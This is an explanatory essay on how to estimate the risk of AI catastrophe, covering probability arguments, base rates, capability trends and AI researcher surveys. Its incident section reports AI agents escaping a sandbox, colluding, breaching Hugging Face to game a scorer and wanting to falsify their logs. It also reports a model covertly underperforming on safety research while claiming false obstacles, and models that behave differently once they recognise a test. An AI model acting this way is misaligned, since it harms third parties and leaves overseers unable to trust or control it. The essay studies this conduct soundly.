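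The form of the argument explains only part of the gap between the 5% and 77% estimates. In the three-premise version, Soares gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, while Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. They differ most on the last premise, that badly aligned systems, once deployed, would cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting, as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. Soares answered that few systems capable of a trillion dollars of damage would be incapable of killing everyone. He also expected governments to waste any warning, and cited the failure to ban risky virus research after Covid-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but still thought that an AI attack which killed 50 million people would lead to extreme measures.

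### Runaway self-improvement

The faster AI improves, the less time people would have to act on a warning. In the older argument for catastrophe, Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume that recursive self-improvement will soon make AI far more capable than people. Carlsmith relies less on this assumption, but agrees that rapid progress would leave less time to correct mistakes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the expectation of such rapid growth lacks support.

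Bostrom's model divides the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of further progress:

Rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If AI systems do the designing, optimisation power grows with their intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and faster if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In Bostrom's example of the faster case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth well and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

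Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that recalcitrance would fall. He assumed that the doublings had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed rose sharply over time. Economists found that the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Similarly, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the subject is difficult whoever studies it.

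But progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last, because AI systems might add research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Suppose each doubling of their ability also doubles the research they do in a year, and the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and ability grows a thousandfold in less than four years. If every doubling needs three times as much, the same growth takes 113 years. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than difficulty, which we can't tell just from the fact that ideas get harder to find.

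Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, power stations and physical experiments could all be part of that last tenth. This is a good objection to infinite growth within 18 months, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, and governments might struggle to keep up.

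Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends largely on the scale. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say what a thousandfold increase would mean, and this is as much a problem for people who predict an intelligence explosion as for Thorstad.

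*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophical critics of the idea, considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. That seems about right on this evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. They recommended that outsiders test the models' core assumptions and compare their predictions with events.

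Thorstad argues that without runaway growth, people who predict catastrophe have more to prove. Rival projects and governments would have more time to respond, and the AI would have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. He doesn't think Carlsmith has shown how these could permanently disempower humanity, and notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith would say that an AI, unlike fallout, would try to stop people from undoing the damage. Thorstad's objection applies mainly to the fifth premise. A reader who accepted it and lowered that premise's probability from 40% to 5% would get a total risk of about 0.6%.

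### Allowing for a faulty argument

Such a reader should also consider that Thorstad might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result assumes that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is "the argument is sound", the probability we want is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

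Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, which is 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so checking the argument would do more good than refining the one-in-a-million figure.

Ord and his colleagues developed the idea partly for particle physics, where some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The risk may well have been negligible, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small. The same objection applies to calling an AI catastrophe impossible, because the argument for that conclusion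 could also be wrong.

To get a rough idea of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is higher. An argument can fail because of errors in its theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the calculations. Arguments about superintelligence contain little calculation, and their theory and models are much less tested than those of physics, so a 1% chance of error would be very optimistic.

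The formula does not always raise the estimate. It pulls the answer towards whatever the risk would be if the argument failed, as these illustrative cases show:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 99% | 20% | 10% | 81% |

The correction can raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's, but not by much. It lowers an estimate of near-certain doom unless the risk would be just as high if the argument were wrong. In the last row, the chance of survival rises from 1% to 19%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction easy to predict if anyone builds superintelligence. To keep an estimate of 99%, they would need to be almost sure of their reasoning, or think that the danger would remain extreme even if their reasoning were wrong.

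The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. A flaw in an argument for doom or for safety doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, so people have to estimate this risk from their other reasons, and they disagree about those too.

A second, independent argument would raise the risk estimate. If two arguments each support a 99% risk and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 4%, and the overall risk goes back up to about 95%. But most arguments for AI catastrophe share premises, especially instrumental convergence, and if that premise is wrong, many of them fail together.

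## Past cases, base rates and trends

Forecasters who distrust long arguments can look at past events instead. For superintelligence, it is hard to decide which events are similar enough to count.

### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. For example, smokers tend to die younger than average and marathon runners older, so an insurer with few records of marathon runners who smoke must decide which group to use to estimate such a person's lifespan. Philosophers usually treat this reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories also face it, including those that define probability as a degree of belief. A theory can avoid the problem by allowing any set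 of consistent beliefs, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities.

Hájek proposes treating all probability as conditional. The runner has one probability of dying given that they smoke, another given that they run marathons, and none that is independent of such descriptions. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one. The insurer still has to decide which figure to base the premium on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

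Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they have many customers, and a company that overcharges marathon runners will eventually see the error in its accounts. Roth and Tolbert argue more generally in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

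Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology accepts that no event has one correct reference class and that AI differs from other cases only in degree. It quotes Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. The paper considers human extinction by AI much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

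Estimates of asteroid risk are based on frequent small impacts and known physics. If an impact ten times as energetic is eight times as rare, then one a million times as energetic is 8⁶, or about 260,000, times as rare. Astronomers can check this answer by searching the sky for the asteroids themselves.

People could count small AI disasters, but nobody knows how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. An event that kills 800 million people is about seven tenfold steps larger than one that kills 50. If each step makes an event five times as rare, the larger event is about 80,000 times as rare as the smaller one. If each step makes it twenty times as rare, the larger event is over a billion times as rare. There is no good theory for estimating AI risk either. Some forecasters estimate the computing power AGI will need from the number of computations in a human brain, but Narayanan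 and Kapoor point out that this method rests on much shakier assumptions than asteroid models do and doesn't address loss of control.

### Four candidate classes

A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. But that figure reflects climate, disease and competition in the wild, and a narrower comparison suggests a much higher risk. At least three other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all of them died out as our species spread. If superintelligence would be to us what we were to them, extinction looks likely. Researchers still dispute how much our ancestors had to do with it, though, and plenty of less intelligent animals live alongside us. The comparison is also limited because none of those species designed its successor.

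The spread of farming and the industrial revolution are the closest precedents for an economy transformed by AGI. The human population grew during both, and the industrial revolution eventually made most people much richer, although it was a disaster for many of the peoples that industrial powers conquered. These cases suggest that humanity will survive, but that some groups will lose far more than others. They fit badly because steam engines replaced muscle and left people to do the planning, which AGI could also take over.

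Technological accidents are far more numerous. A gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, and the collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands. No accident has killed anywhere near 10% of humanity. Judging by past accidents, then, AI accidents will be common, mostly local, and followed by repairs. But engineers could repair the damage from past accidents partly because gas disperses and floodwater drains away, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal might keep causing harm and resist the repairs.

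Sceptics often prefer to use failed prophecies of doom as the reference class. Many people have announced a date for the end of the world, and every date that has passed was wrong. However, this record measures the reliability of prophets. If people predict doom as often in safe times as in dangerous ones, their predictions carry no information, and we should keep our earlier estimate rather than lower it to zero. This reference class also counts a warning as a failure when people prevented the disaster by acting on it. In 1974 chemists warned that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases would destroy the ozone layer, and the worst didn't happen because governments phased the gases out.

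Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the first three of these classes and say that none provides any information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Someone could agree that the classes fit poorly but reply that forecasters should therefore use several and give a wide range of estimates, and that refusing to give any estimate discards information. Tetlock thinks that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to classes a forecaster could have used.

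It is hard to decide how much weight to give each reference class, because nothing in the historical record settles which weights are right. If a forecaster takes the class of extinct human species to imply a 90% chance of extinction and gives it a tenth of the weight, their forecast will be at least 9%, whatever the other classes imply. With a hundredth of the weight, the same class adds only 0.9 percentage points. Choosing weights explicitly does make people show their reasons. Anyone whose forecast is below 0.1% must be giving that class less than about 1/900 of the weight or interpreting it differently, and others can ask them why.

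### Laplace's rule of succession

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used several weak reference classes in this way to estimate when AGI will arrive. Davidson defines AGI strictly, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Each day, or here each year, is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, and so a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of failure. The chance that the next m trials all fail is

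(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That gives 70 years without AGI by 2026, and a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI within ten more. Other starting dates are just as easy to defend:

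| Start of the count | Years without AGI | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1800, the industrial revolution | 226 | 4% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000, when computing power to match a brain became affordable, on one estimate | 26 | 27% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 40% |

Davidson found worse problems with the rule. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so someone applying it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within a decade. That figure also depends on how long a trial lasts, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

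To fix this, Davidson starts from a lower chance of success, based on other ambitious projects. One class of such projects is technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and Davidson's eleven examples took a median of 75 years. After weighing four such classes, Davidson settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have passed without AGI, the simplest version of the new formula gives the chance of AGI in the next m years as m/(N + n + m − 1). For N = 300 and a count from 1956, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 falls from 12% to 2.6%.

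Davidson also tried measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing so fast that the coming years would contain many more trials, which multiplied the estimate by two to four. Combining these versions in 2021, Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, with plausible assumptions giving results from 1% to 18%.

These are the beliefs of an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson intended the estimate as a prior for people to adjust in light of other evidence, and a great deal of such evidence was available by 2026.

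We also can't use the rule to predict what AGI would do, because correct arithmetic gives very different answers depending on which past cases we count. AI has existed for 70 years without wiping out humanity or abolishing ageing, so the formula gives each a 12% chance of happening by 2036. If we instead count the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed, the chance of human extinction within ten years is 0.005%. If we count the two great economic transformations, neither of which ended in extinction, the chance that the next one will is 1/4.

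### What our survival shows

Some people take 200,000 years of survival as a sign that humanity is hard to kill. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such records mislead, because nobody is left to examine the record of a catastrophe that killed everyone. ("Anthropic" here comes from the Greek for human and has nothing to do with the company.)

Suppose 200 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending intelligent life. About 100 planets will have an eruption, and intelligent life will survive on about 10 of those. That leaves 110 planets where someone can study the past, and only 10 of them, or 9%, will have an eruption in their geological record. The real chance was 5.5 times as high. If eruptions were deadlier, even fewer of the surviving planets would have one in their record, and if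 eruptions always killed everyone, none would, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't support any confident estimate of the probability of an event that would be certain to wipe us out.

The main objection, from *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), is that this reasoning overlooks the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose the planets face the same danger in ten successive periods. About 1 planet in 400 will survive all ten if the chance of an eruption is 50% each time, compared with about 43 in 100 if the chance is 9%. A planet that has lasted that long is therefore much more likely to be one of the safer kind, unless dangerous planets vastly outnumbered safe ones at the start. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the one Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the observed frequency over a long record is still a good guide.

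Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and who estimates the danger in the ordinary way from Earth's geological record. An Earthling with the same record has the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for their answers to differ. Some philosophers would object that the number of observers in a possible world affects how much we should believe in it. Thomas expects controversy on this point, but thinks we shouldn't have to settle it before using ordinary reasoning about chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow* likewise concludes that the simple estimate from past frequency is probably sound, but allows a high chance of having missed something because so many clever people disagree.

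Thomas's argument seems stronger, and if so, our long survival is good evidence that natural hazards rarely cause extinction. On one calculation that Thomas discusses, our survival is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000.

Humanity's survival over the past 200,000 years is weak evidence about superintelligence, because no superintelligence existed in that time. The 70 years of AI research add little, because for nearly all of that time AI systems were too weak to threaten humanity. We would have survived them however dangerous their successors turn out to be.

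### Trends in what AI can do

There are many measurements of AI's abilities, though past cases may be scarce. The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take only minutes on a task that takes people ten hours.

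The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from its earlier estimate of seven. The horizon grows about tenfold a year at the new rate, compared with about threefold at the old one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found the tenfold rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. If the new rate continues, models will have even odds of completing tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by about autumn 2028. At the old rate, they would reach that point in mid-2030.

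Each point on the curve is a rough estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it properly. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that earlier model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

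The curve describes tasks that researchers can score automatically. Such tasks need a clear right answer, which much real work lacks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons on real work. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam finds that abilities are still rising, but anyone who reads "27 hours" as a description of office work would be badly misled.

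The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Soon afterwards it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Such an index can rank models, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A rise from 160 to 174 need not be the same improvement as one from 146 to 160, so the shape of the line on the chart doesn't prove that progress is steady or speeding up.

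METR found stronger evidence of a speed-up when Anthropic let it examine internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Even if improvements get harder to find, as Thorstad claims, the extra research effort seems to be outpacing the difficulty for now. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually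 slow, which would exaggerate the change.

These trends are somewhat useful for forecasting capability, and simple extrapolation has often beaten human forecasters. Sarma and colleagues find predictive value in the growth of computing power, in investment, and in scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with the resources used to train it. They also warn that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, after which the scores provide little information.

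A trend in a technology's power is not enough to predict its consequences. Between 1945 and 1961, the largest nuclear explosion grew from about 20 kilotons to 50 megatons, doubling roughly every year and a half. Later bombs got smaller, so anyone who extended that trend would have been wrong about their size. The trend also couldn't have shown whether there would be a nuclear war, which depended on what governments wanted and feared, how well their safeguards worked, and probably luck.

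The same gap appears in discussions of METR's findings at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects that if it comes that soon it will probably kill everyone. The data bear on the date, but the expectation of death comes from the arguments about goals and control. A reader who rejects those arguments can accept all of METR's data and keep a p(doom) of 1%. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete when asked, not what the model would do with that ability if nobody were checking.

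## Tests and incidents with today's AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems behave when they have a chance to misbehave. These systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, so the results help predict what a superintelligence would do only if it would go wrong in similar ways.

### Behaviour that nobody intended

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, so it depended on the apparent reason for writing the code. Ordinary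 tests would have caught this model, though, because its bad behaviour was conspicuous.

OpenAI's researchers later noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when they gave it safety research. They built a coding test with pairs of similar tasks, and described one task in each pair as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag it.

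Soares took the surprise as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, saw no evidence of a strategy and thought a simpler explanation was that Astra considers such tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits Williams's explanation well. Williams added that hidden underperformance can slow safety research whatever its cause.

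### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out a task in many steps, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities and had switched off some safeguards to reveal the full extent of those abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

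Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They sought Hugging Face's data to learn how that program worked.

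Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused, according to the LessWrong version of the report. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions. In every such case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

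Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the first warning signs to early May. In late June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. Let H be the claim that superintelligence built with current methods would cause an existential catastrophe, and let E be an incident like the breach. Then

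P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose your credence in H is 5%, and you think such an incident had an 80% chance of happening by now if H is true and a 40% chance if H is false. Your new credence should be 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95), or about 9.5%. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so 20% and 10% would give the same answer. If you think the incident was equally likely either way, your credence should stay at 5%.

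| Credence before | Equally likely either way | Twice as likely if H is true | Ten times as likely if H is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

People who agree that the evidence is strong can therefore still disagree widely about how likely H is. If the evidence is ten times as likely when H is true as when it is false, a person who starts with a 0.1% probability for H ends up at about 1%, still well below where the second person began.

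They may also disagree about the ratio. A pessimist would say the breach is what we should expect if developers can't reliably control what their systems aim for. Hundreds of agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls the breach a major warning shot and says it might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

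A sceptic can point out that the agents had impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, and that the main model was a prototype OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Persistent software might behave this way in those conditions whether or not superintelligence would be dangerous. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they sought power for its own sake.

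But the sceptic's last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with a harmless goal will seek access and resources if they help it reach that goal, as these agents did. The breach therefore supports Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build capable systems that don't seek unintended power. Because people detected the attack and stopped it, the breach is much weaker evidence for his fifth premise, that the damage would grow until nearly everyone had lost power.

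Under Bayes' rule, if an incident would raise your credence from 5% to 9.5%, a period without one should lower it, to about 1.7% with the figures above. Pessimists who treat every incident as confirmation should therefore have become less worried in years without incidents, and sceptics who consider incidents uninformative can't cite their absence as a sign of safety.

How much weight a fault deserves also depends on how hard people looked for it. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for faults in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. A search this thorough would probably find faults in a fairly safe model too, so each discovery should change a person's credence less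 than the same behaviour in ordinary use would.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that practice on weak systems can't remove the main danger. If a safety method fails on an AI too weak to defeat its makers, the makers can fix the method and try again. But the method also has to work on the first AI that could defeat them, and if it fails then, nobody will be able to fix it. Their book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

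On this view, we could still learn a lot from weak systems, but the method might fail because things change once an AI is able to win, including its opportunity to act against its makers. An AI that shares its makers' aims and one that is waiting until it can beat them would both behave well in tests. If both are equally likely to behave well, we can't use good behaviour to tell which one we have.

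The Hugging Face agents planned the attack in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and did little to disguise it. This is some evidence against careful, long-term deception in these models, though not in later ones.

People who expect gradual progress reply that there will be no single first try. They expect each model to be only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can find its faults while they are still correctable and use models they already trust to watch the new ones. OpenAI works in roughly this way. After the breach, it built a new test based on the incident. *GPT-6 Astra* then introduced the model as OpenAI's most aligned yet, but that model turned out to underperform on safety research. Repairing a known fault didn't prevent a new one, although OpenAI found the new one too.

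It matters how much capabilities increase from one model to the next, and some increases have been large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

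Steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with 80% reliability, it will finish the whole task about 1% of the time. At 99% reliability, it will finish about 82% of the time. People who expect gradual progress could therefore be right about the underlying ability and still be surprised, because whether an AI can defeat its makers depends on whether it can complete the whole task.

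The gradualists' case would be stronger if developers could predict a new model's faults from those of weaker models, and if repairs kept working in later models during ordinary use. Unprecedented faults, or repairs that fail in the next generation, would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

The record so far is mixed. The breach had precursors, as gradualists would expect, but people failed to act on them. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks whether such misbehaviour emerges suddenly or comes from particular training runs. According to OpenAI's report, the research agents that set up the July message board had been trained when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet. If training strengthened this behaviour, developers may be able to correct it. Astra's underperformance on safety research is better evidence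 against the gradualist view, because it did not appear in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise tests

Such observations are hard to interpret if models behave differently in tests. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The study found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. The models often detect that the environment looks fake or that a task is bait.

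In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the statement and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used only one environment, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the difference between the models is large.

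Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they treat situations as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to do this, and to let it affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether treating the situation as a test made Mythos behave better or worse.

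AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Models passed 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose, whether true or false, did.

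Test scores can therefore make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. They are more reliable for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models with better scores in this study also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking isn't enough to estimate p(doom), because the safest model available might still be too dangerous. Comparisons across generations may also mislead if newer models recognise more of the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this to mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

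### Abilities that are hard to score

Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. When a model passes every attempt at a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with AISI's network, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. Other abilities can't be scored against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

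Companies may come to depend on AI to do the research that keeps stronger AI under control, so it matters for safety whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this. An AI model wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

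The test used so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so models that are good at those tasks don't seem to have good judgment about research as a result.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had little chance to reason and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, and nobody will know which proposals were good until someone carries out the research.

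## Surveys of AI researchers

A more direct way to use experts' judgment is to ask many of them how they expect advanced AI to turn out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and pays about $50 for a completed survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the latest results, which date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got responses to about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

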